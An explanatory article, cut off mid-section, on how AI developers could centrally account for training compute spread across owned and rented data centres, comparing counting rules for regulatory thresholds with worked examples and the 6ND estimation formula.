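# Centralised accounting of training compute across a developer's data centres

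## What is training compute, and what does it mean to account for it centrally?

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. A large developer usually spreads its computers across data centres it owns and others where it rents space, so the records of the operations behind a single model may be split among several sites and companies. Centralised accounting means combining those records in one compute ledger, which lists how much computing the developer had, what it did with it and how much each use consumed. The European Union and other authorities attach legal duties to models above a certain amount of training compute, and these duties work only if somebody can state the amount.

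### Chips, models and operations

An AI chip is a processor that carries out the arithmetic of AI models efficiently, such as Nvidia's H100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, defines a cluster as an interconnected collection of servers full of such chips, and a data centre as the facility that hosts one or more clusters. Where a data centre ends is partly a convention, so two accurate records could list different numbers of sites for the same chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, under 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them.

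A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of text, and the training program changes the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. Post-training then fits the model to its purpose, for instance with examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or with rewards for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

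Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. A year later, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put post-training at about 20% of the total compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They said they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier. One model is weak evidence of a trend, but an account that stops at the end of pre-training now risks leaving out a significant share of training compute.

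The unit of the account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's older A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second; a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The H100 has a peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that was standard for training when Erben and colleagues wrote. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues put the total at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

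No chip runs at its peak rate for long, because it has to wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Engineers describe the loss with two measures. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak rate used for operations the model's mathematics requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the share used for all operations the chip performs, including repeats. Chips repeat operations because computing a result again, known as recomputation, can be quicker than fetching it from memory. If a chip runs at half its peak rate and one operation in five is a repeat, its HFU is 50% and its MFU is 40%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of MFU in language-model training.

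### Why governments count operations

Before a model is on the market, and ideally before it exists, regulators would like to know what it can do and what harm might follow. Tests cannot help before the model exists, but training compute can, since a developer can work it out in advance from the planned size of the model and amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that companies do this anyway, because a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips is too expensive to start without a plan.

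The expense of large training runs is part of the case for rules that apply only to them. By their estimate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in chip rental and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic and excluding staff and experiments. Such rules therefore fall on firms that can afford to comply and do not affect universities and small companies.

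Computing also depends on physical hardware, which Baker and colleagues compare with the other things an inspector might track. Electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would mean monitoring much of the economy. Data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to hide. AI chips are easier to track because thousands of them fill a building, they have few other uses, and they leave financial records. A compute provider, which is a company that rents out chips, can also see how much a customer used without looking at the customer's code or data.

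Scaling laws are empirical regularities that link training compute to capability. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, which tend to go with better performance on practical tasks, and better performance tends to go with greater potential for harm. Each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, and want it used only as a first filter to pick out the models worth examining. Evaluations of those models should then determine which precautions each one needs.

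The main weakness of training compute as a measure of capability is that methods improve, so a fixed number of operations produces more capability every year. Erben and colleagues cite a test of school mathematics on which models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy. With better training data, researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, using extra compute equal to about 2% of its original training compute. Small models that do well on one test still seem to lack the breadth of large ones, so this result doesn't prove that size no longer matters. Some newer systems also use extra compute while they answer a question, which improves the answers but doesn't count towards training compute.

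Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress rather than evasion, because a developer using the methods it has on a given day cannot cut its compute without getting a worse model. This is a fair answer to the worry about evasion, but a weaker one to the worry, which they attribute to a paper by Hooker, that a threshold may soon be obsolete. A fixed legal threshold will cover different sorts of models each year, so somebody has to keep adjusting it. Even the direction is disputed, because better methods are a reason to lower the threshold and a regulator's limited staff is a reason to raise it. Interpreting a compute total is separate from counting the compute, which has also become harder.

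### Why one developer's computing lies in many places

The electricity available at a site limits how much computing it can support. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene is third with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

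Even so, the largest site is far too small to meet a leading developer's needs. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. That is over three times New Carlisle's capacity. The two figures may measure power differently, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion. Similarly, Quartz (2026) reports about seven gigawatts of planned capacity for OpenAI's Stargate programme, of which Abilene is one site.

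Other companies own much of this capacity. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) cites Reuters' figures from Anthropic's confidential stock-market filing: commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, plus up to $84.5 billion for capacity associated with SpaceX. Anthropic can largely cancel the SpaceX arrangement with 90 days' notice, so the number of chips in its compute accounts could fall sharply within about three months.

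A single rented site may involve several firms. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* describes about 350 megawatts of capacity in Texas, which Hut 8 is developing, Lambda will offer as a cloud service on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic will use. Another agreement covers about 460 megawatts from Nscale in West Virginia. When several firms share a site, an outsider who asks for "the owner's records" has to specify which firm they mean.

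The chips differ too. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware, and in July it agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of capacity from AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). Older generations of chips also stay in use alongside newer ones. The industry bills by the chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour, but an hour on an H100 allows about three times as many operations as an hour on an A100. A developer with a mixed fleet therefore needs to convert chip-hours into operations before adding them up.

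### One run on three sites

A hypothetical developer trains one model at three sites. It owns sites A and B and rents site C. Every chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation. Site A uses 40,000 chips for 60 days (5.184 million seconds), so it performs 40,000 × 5.184 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Site | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
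|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (owned) | 40,000 | 60 | 57.6 million | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| B (owned) | 20,000 | 60 | 28.8 million | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| C (rented) | 20,000 | 30 | 14.4 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Whole run | | | 100.8 million | 1.45 × 10²⁶ |

Suppose a rule applies from 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that lawmakers have used. The run as a whole exceeds the threshold by 45%, but no single site reaches it. Even with correct records at every site, an inspector with full access to site A would find a run 17% below the threshold, and the provider at site C would see about a fifth of the amount that triggers the duty.

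The result also depends on the utilisation figure. At 20%, the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues give, the whole run comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold. At 60%, site A alone exceeds the threshold. The total passes 10²⁶ at a utilisation of about 28%, so a developer can put the run on the wrong side of the threshold, by mistake or deliberately, by using a different utilisation figure.

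The developer in the example has to split its run, but another might do so to avoid detection. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the role compute providers could play in regulation, describes a customer who trains a model piece by piece with several providers or under several accounts, so that no single total reaches the threshold. It compares this to a bank customer breaking a large payment into small ones. The paper proposes that each provider monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, because the use of 20,000 chips is conspicuous even if the customer leaves after a month. That should work against someone who moves from one provider to the next, but it is weaker when the sites run in parallel, because each provider then sees only part of the rate as well as only part of the total.

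### What "centralised" can mean

Accounting for training compute centrally can mean keeping a single record. Someone enters all three rows of the table in the same ledger, in the same unit, and marks them as belonging to the same model. That person needs access to every site's data but doesn't need control over any chips.

Central accounting is different from having a single budget-holder, which is one person or committee that decides which project gets which chips, and for how long. Having a single budget-holder makes a central record easier to compile, but does not produce one. Companies already keep central accounts in money. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's filing breaks down a half-year computing bill of $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, to serving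 customers. This breakdown is useful to investors, but a sum for all research does not show how many operations went into any one model.

The word can also refer to a single outside authority, such as a regulator or an international inspectorate, that receives or keeps the record. Baker and colleagues propose a system of this kind, in which owners and users of large clusters would declare what they have and what they do with it. A verifier would check the declarations by technical means, many of which nobody has built yet. They warn that such a system could concentrate information and power without restraints on it.

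A regulator could collect bills from every provider even if the developer itself never draws up a total. The regulator would then know how many chip-hours the developer used at A, B and C, but the bills would not show that all of them went into one model. Data traffic between the sites might suggest this, but to establish it the regulator would need the developer's own attribution, meaning its assignment of recorded computing to a particular model or purpose.

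### Two senses of "compute accounting"

Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute one customer used on one cluster. The provider can make a rough estimate from its billing data by multiplying the number of chips assigned to the customer by the hours, the peak rate per chip and an assumed utilisation. It can make a better estimate with hardware readings, such as the chips' own counters of executed instructions. The total is useful even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was doing, because no single job on that cluster can have used more than the customer's total. For site C, that limit is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

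Baker and colleagues use the same words for a comparison between the sources of compute and its declared uses. The sources are everything the developer's known clusters could have done or did do. The declared uses are those the developer has reported and a verifier has confirmed. Ideally, the uses add up to 100% of the sources. Suppose site A turns out to have had 50,000 chips running for those 60 days, but the developer has declared only the 40,000 in the training run. Then 14.4 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. At the same utilisation, they amount to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the whole contribution of site C. The verifier has to ask about this compute, because the spare chips may have been used to answer customers' questions or to train another model.

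An estimate, as Heim and colleagues use the term, can be exactly right and still not reveal that gap, because it isn't compared with any other figure. A company-wide ledger needs such estimates from every site, and then the comparison that Baker and colleagues describe to check whether any are missing.

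## Which computation belongs to a model's total?

In the three-site example, every operation went into one training run, so nobody had to decide which ones to count. In real projects, a developer also uses its chips to generate training data, train helper models, test ideas and build versions that it later discards. Published rules differ on whether this work counts towards a model's total, enough that the same model can be above a threshold under one rule and below it under another.

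Four texts give such rules in some detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives the narrowest in a short 2024 brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the broadest in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU count everything by default, with extensive exceptions. The EU's own rule is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will enforce the Act according to them, which gives them more practical weight than the other three texts.

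### Repeated and abandoned work

The Frontier Model Forum leaves recomputation, the repeating of operations to save memory, out of the total because it doesn't make the model more capable. The European Commission lets developers leave it out. Casper and colleagues regard the exclusion as a loophole. They want to count the operations the hardware performed, including those the model didn't need in theory, such as multiplications by zero.

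The narrow rule, which excludes repeated computation, is the better measure of the model. Two developers could train identical models on identical data, and under the broad rule the one with less memory would report more compute. But the broad rule is easier to check, because readings taken from the chips include the repeats, which someone would have to subtract under the narrow rule. Erben and colleagues don't say which rule they prefer. They measure efficiency by MFU, which excludes repeats, but they also say that estimates from hardware typically capture all computation.

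Discarded branches are harder to classify. A developer may train several versions of a model with different settings and keep only one. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the others because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues also exclude them, because they think such experiments advance the field in general more than they improve one model. Casper and colleagues disagree, arguing that training several models and choosing the best is part of how the developer got a good one. Suppose a developer trains five versions at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and releases the best. The model's total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if only the released version counts and 15 × 10²⁵ if all five do. If choosing among the five made the model better, the smaller total omits compute that contributed to it.

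The European Commission does not specifically address discarded branches. It exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. This exemption seems to cover a branch that taught the engineers something before they deleted it. If a program trains fifty candidates and automatically picks the one with the best score, it is less clear whether the exemption covers the other forty-nine, because humans may learn nothing from them.

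When hardware fails, a training run restarts from the last saved copy and loses the work done since. None of the four texts has a specific rule for this lost work, although the broad principle in Casper and colleagues would include it. The amount is probably small. Hardware failed about every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced MFU by only 1%.

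### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Generating it can take a lot of compute. In a joint article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter estimate that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though they call phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

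The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, including the rejected ones, because the developer needed the full set to find the ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other web data. But the annex does not say what happens if a developer generates a large dataset, publishes it and then trains on it. On a literal reading, publishing the dataset would remove the computation that generated it from the developer's total.

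Erben and colleagues had advised against counting reusable synthetic data. Anyone can store it and train other models on it, so they see it as more like an ordinary dataset than a step in training. They also doubt that anyone could attribute its compute consistently, because one developer might keep a tenth of the generated answers and another a hundredth, so the same text could represent very different amounts of compute. They acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed the Act on this point.

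The objection about rejection rates seems weak where the developer runs the generator itself, because its records show the chip-hours for the whole batch, however many answers it kept. The objection is much stronger where the developer buys the answers. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research paper with an unusually detailed compute disclosure, lists about 3,500 H100-hours for generating tasks and environments, on top of roughly 61,000 hours of experiments. For the commercial models that supplied some of the comparison data, it can give only the cost, about $2,800.

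Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate in such cases, based on the market price of computing. They also propose a separate threshold in money, because a developer that buys answers knows what it paid but may not know how many operations were used. Using both thresholds would limit the loopholes in each, because machine-made data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while people's work is expensive but uses no compute.

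### Teacher models

In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may be trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, which is much more informative than the correct word alone. Epoch AI and its co-authors cite an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and needed 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta has since used the method for its smaller Llama 4 models.

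Distilling a teacher model into a student uses compute in three places: training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs (answers or probabilities), and training the student. Everyone counts the student's training. Erben and colleagues would also count generating the outputs if they are used for that particular student, but not the teacher's training. If two models train together and each improves the other, they would count the training of both in full. The European Commission also excludes the teacher's training. It doesn't mention the teacher's outputs under distillation, but its rule on private synthetic data covers them if they are text, and its general rule is to count whatever compute contributed to the model's capabilities.

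Casper and colleagues also count the compute used to train the teacher. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said had direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the development costs of R1, the stronger model that served as its teacher, which DeepSeek had not reported. If a rule exempted teachers, a developer could spend most of its compute on a large model, keep that model in-house and release only students with low totals. This is the best argument for counting the teacher's training, because distillation is now ordinary practice.

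The broad rule is difficult to apply when the teacher model belongs to another developer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention that Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. MiniMax had no way to know how much compute Claude's training took. Casper and colleagues count compute that a developer incurs through purchases and partnerships, which includes the compute used to generate the answers. They don't say whether a purchase also includes a share of the compute used to train the teacher.

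### Reinforcement learning and its helper models

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A scoring program rates them, and the training program changes the model's parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing rollouts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the learning would have left out more than 99% of the total.

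They therefore count rollouts, even though their basic test is whether computation directly contributes to changes in the parameters. The deciding question is whether the computation produced material that depends on the current state of the model being trained. AlphaGo Zero's games did depend on it, and they would have been much less useful for training a different program. The European Commission does not list rollouts by name, but they clearly contribute to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's brief does not discuss them. This omission matters more now than when the brief was written, because reinforcement learning was then a small part of training.

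The scoring program is often a model too. The European Commission lets developers leave out the training of such reward models but doesn't specify whether running them counts. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report whose compute tables follow the Commission's annex, counts it, adding a separate block for the 32 chips that ran a judging model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. This seems right under the general rule, since without the scores there would have been nothing to learn from.

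Epoch AI and its co-authors also object to leaving out the training of reward models. They note that OpenAI's researchers attributed their gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a strong reward model.

Some of these items are too small to make much difference to the total. Erben and colleagues calculated that the Allen Institute for AI used roughly 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to fit a 405-billion-parameter model to people's preferences with one popular method, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the model's original training. They would let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, whereas the Frontier Model Forum allows approximations of up to 5%. A 20% allowance is generous near a threshold. A developer with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 1.9 × 10²⁵ of smaller items could report 9 × 10²⁵ and stay below a threshold of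 10²⁶, although its full total would be 1.09 × 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds operate on a scale of factors of ten, and they would let the authority ask for any item it considers risky.

### Merged models and models taken from others

A developer can also build a model from existing ones, by averaging their parameters or by starting a new run from an old model. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model work on any given input. They propose counting only the largest component, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission says to include the compute used to produce the weights that went into the model, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer trains the combination further as one model, the Frontier Model Forum also counts 10²⁶ FLOP, plus the compute for the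 joint training. If the developer only switches between ten separate models to produce answers, the Forum treats them as ten models.

Erben and colleagues count only the largest model because capability does not grow in proportion to compute when a developer combines models. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and would revisit it if that happened. Their advice is also uneven, because they add the models' compute together when a developer fuses separately trained text and image models or averages models' parameters. A developer with a choice of methods would therefore have a reason to describe its work as a mixture of experts, for which only the largest model counts.

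Casper and colleagues say that a developer who downloads somebody else's open model need not count its original training, because the figure is often unobtainable and the capability was already available to everyone. If the developer itself published the model recently, for instance within six months before the new project began, they suggest that regulators may want to count that training. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. Their definition of a developer includes companies in a formal partnership, so two partners couldn't reset the count by splitting the work between them.

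The European Commission makes no such exemption for open weights in its annex. If a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it with another 1.5 × 10²⁵, the total is 10.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's rule and 1.5 × 10²⁵ under the rule with the exemption. The higher figure is a better guide to what the model can do, but the lower one better reflects what the company did and is the only one it can prove from its own records.

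### Safety work

Casper and colleagues exempt work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for threats to national security. Counting this work would give a developer close to a threshold a reason to do less of it. Because companies might label ordinary improvements as safety work, Casper and colleagues require a written justification that an auditor can examine.

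Erben and colleagues advise against exempting any training computation on safety grounds, because safety methods often make a model more capable in other ways and the effects are hard to separate. For example, the same stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model more helpful and better at refusing requests. The European Commission exempts evaluations and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour if they are purely diagnostic, but it counts any computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, so fine-tuning a model to refuse requests counts.

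This boundary looks sensible. Tests are easy to separate from training, and training for refusals usually uses so little compute compared with pre-training that counting it would rarely discourage anyone from doing it.

### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer uses 17 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a project, divided as in the table. It trained the teacher itself and has not published the teacher or the synthetic data. The figure for reinforcement learning includes the rollouts, the figure for the teacher covers only its training, and none of the work was purely for safety. Amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP appears as 10.

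| Item | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Synthetic data | 1 | no rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Discarded branch | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | no rule | 0 | 1.5 |
| Teacher model | 5 | no rule | 0 | 0 | 5 |
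| Total, without the items that have no rule | 17 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Above 10²⁶? | | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the broadest rule puts the model above 10²⁶. The result would be the same if some of the facts were different. For example, if the teacher were another company's open model, Casper and colleagues would exclude it and still get 12.

The lower totals depend on how the gaps in the definitions are filled. If a regulator using the Frontier Model Forum brief decided that synthetic data and teachers count, the total would rise from 8 to 14. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, counting recomputation would bring the total to 9.5. If the model also generated the synthetic data during its own training, so that the data depended on the model's current state, the total would be 10.5 and the model would cross the threshold. The European Commission's total includes zero for the discarded branch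 on the assumption that the branch produced only lessons for the engineers.

The totals also differ by more than the error the Commission tolerates. It asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, but the highest total here is more than twice the lowest. An exact measurement is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know which rule the developer followed. The choice of rule wouldn't change whether the EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk, because the threshold is 10²⁵ and even the lowest total is eight times that.

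Published estimates can follow yet another rule. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training but leaves out ancillary uses such as generating synthetic data, so it would give this model about 8. A developer could therefore report 9 to the Commission while a public database listed 8, without either figure being a mistake.

Casper and colleagues would deal with most of these differences by requiring an itemised report, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. Readers could then apply any of the four rules, which they can't do with only a total. The evidence suggests that developers could produce such a report. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* lists about 1,000 H100-hours for failed runs, calibration and pilots separately from the main experiments, and *Thomson* reports each stage of training on its own line. But these projects are far smaller than those of a leading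 developer, which has many more teams and experiments to keep apart.

### Whether a fuller count is a better guide

The case for narrow rules is partly that they reduce developers' work. Erben and colleagues want to spare developers from tracking every minor technique, and they point out that a chip's utilisation reading cannot separate two jobs running on it at the same time. If a rule exempts a particular technique, the developer may have to run it on separate hardware to measure it. The same problem arises under any rule with exceptions, including their own. A rule that counted everything would be simpler to apply on a single chip, but someone would then have to decide which project the chip's computation belonged to.

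The other argument for narrow rules is that they produce a total that reflects what shaped the final model. Epoch AI and its co-authors doubt that any simple sum can reflect this well. Their main example is OpenAI's o1. It scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science and 95% on hard mathematics problems, while GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. They think o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has confirmed neither. The same amount of extra pre-training would have changed almost nothing. If they are right, the 2 units of reinforcement learning in the worked example could matter more to the model's reasoning than several of the 6 units of pre-training.

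They also object that existing counts leave out much of the compute used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which is an argument for broader rules. No counting rule can meet their remaining objection, which is that a developer can make a model more capable without further training by giving it tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which owes part of its ability to the software around the model.

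One could weight each kind of compute differently, but the authors say nobody yet understands the separate effects well enough, let alone how the methods interact. Like Heim and Koessler, they would still use compute as a first filter. Itemised records would at least let researchers study these effects. Outsiders now mostly have one number per model and have to guess how the developer divided it.

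### Costs that several models share

Suppose a developer trains one base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes ten variants, each with a further 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a threshold on capability, each variant's total has to be 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because each variant contains everything the base model learned. But adding the ten totals counts the base model's compute ten times, giving 65 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the developer used only 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

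Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. A regulator checking whether one variant is above a threshold needs 6.5, while a verifier checking whether the developer's chips could have done all the declared work needs 11. If the verifier added up the model totals instead, the developer would seem to have used six times as much computing as it did, and a large hidden project could go unnoticed. A compute ledger therefore has to count the base model's computation once and record which variants used it.

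Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher and 3 × 10²⁵ to train each of its four students. If the rule counts teachers, each student's total is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the four totals add up to 32 × 10²⁵, although the developer used only 17 × 10²⁵. A threshold should still count the teacher's full compute towards each student. Dividing it among the students would give each a total of 4.25 × 10²⁵, which may seem fairer, but a student doesn't learn less from its teacher because the developer trained three others. Division would also let the developer lower every student's total by training more students.

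A teacher and its student can also share a base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 units of compute, then makes a teacher from it with 2 units of reinforcement learning and a student from it with 0.5 units of distillation. Adding the teacher's 8 units to the student's 6.5 gives 14.5, but the two models used only 8.5 between them because they share the base. Here the double counting occurs within the student's own total and could push it over a threshold by mistake.

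Erben and colleagues' advice on merged models gives the clearest rule. The shared base counts once, and each specialised version adds only the compute unique to it. If a developer merges two versions that each added 1 to a base of 6, the total is 8 rather than 14. The European Commission tells developers to include the compute behind merged weights but doesn't mention a shared base. It would be strange to read this as an instruction to count the base twice, but the annex would be clearer if it ruled that out.

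The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer with several variants above a threshold need report only the best one in each six-month period, since assessing all of them would be expensive and add little information. This reduces paperwork, but the developer may decide which variant is best, and the most capable one on average is not necessarily the most dangerous. Casper and colleagues do not settle how to treat near-identical models, but they suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate whole developers or families of models. For a family, the distinction between 6.5 and 11 would largely stop mattering.

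### How much computing falls outside the final run

Much of the dispute over discarded branches and experiments depends on how much compute they use. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training compute that year, and another $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. It estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went on smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

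The estimate is rough. The documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter. They listed $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two years and therefore entered as $2 billion. GPT-4.5, one of the largest runs, may have used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a total of about $130 million, and the high ends give about $1.2 billion. Even the higher total is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the finding that final runs were a minority of the spending looks much more reliable than the 10% figure.

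Denain and Wu later found that final training runs also took a minority of research and development compute spending at two Chinese companies that had published accounts before going public. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% in their figure for OpenAI. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, whose cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. They had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

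Newer figures cover the wider split between research and customers, but they do not separate final runs from experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI lists $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for customers, again from press reports.

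All these shares are in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer useful operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Denain and Wu explain that researchers' chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers look for faults, whereas a final run keeps its chips busy. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, a 10% share of the spending for final runs would be about 18% of the operations, which is still a small part of the total.

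This makes the broad rule much more demanding than the worked example suggests. In that example, the discarded branch used a quarter as much compute as pre-training. At OpenAI in 2024, everything outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs, and much of it probably served several models at once. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research which a developer later uses in a model is a grey area. If a company counted all its research towards every model that benefited, even a modest model could exceed the threshold, but if it counted none, it could leave out real development work by labelling it research. The broad rule needs some way to tell a model's own experiments from general research, and only the developer can record the difference while the work is going on.

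## How is training compute measured?

Once a rule determines which computation counts towards a model, developers have to calculate the total, because no instrument shows it for a run on thousands of chips. They use either the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Nearly all the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and almost every parameter is an entry in one of them. When the model processes a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, so each parameter requires two operations. Engineers call this calculation of the model's prediction from the text the forward pass.

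The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters, going layer by layer from the prediction back to the input. At each layer the chip does two multiplications as large as the one in the forward pass. One calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the other passes the error on to the layer before. Each takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four and the whole cycle takes six:

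**Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train a model can be estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with a billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The formula leaves out the final step of updating the parameters, because the training program does this only once per batch of tokens. Batches for Llama 3.1 405B reached 16 million tokens, so even an update that took 20 operations per parameter would add only about a millionth of an operation per parameter per token.

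D counts every repetition of the training data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset as D would make the total 164 times too small. Another common error comes from papers that count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its database of models, counts them as two, as chip makers do when they state peak rates. Mixing the two conventions makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

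### When six is the wrong number

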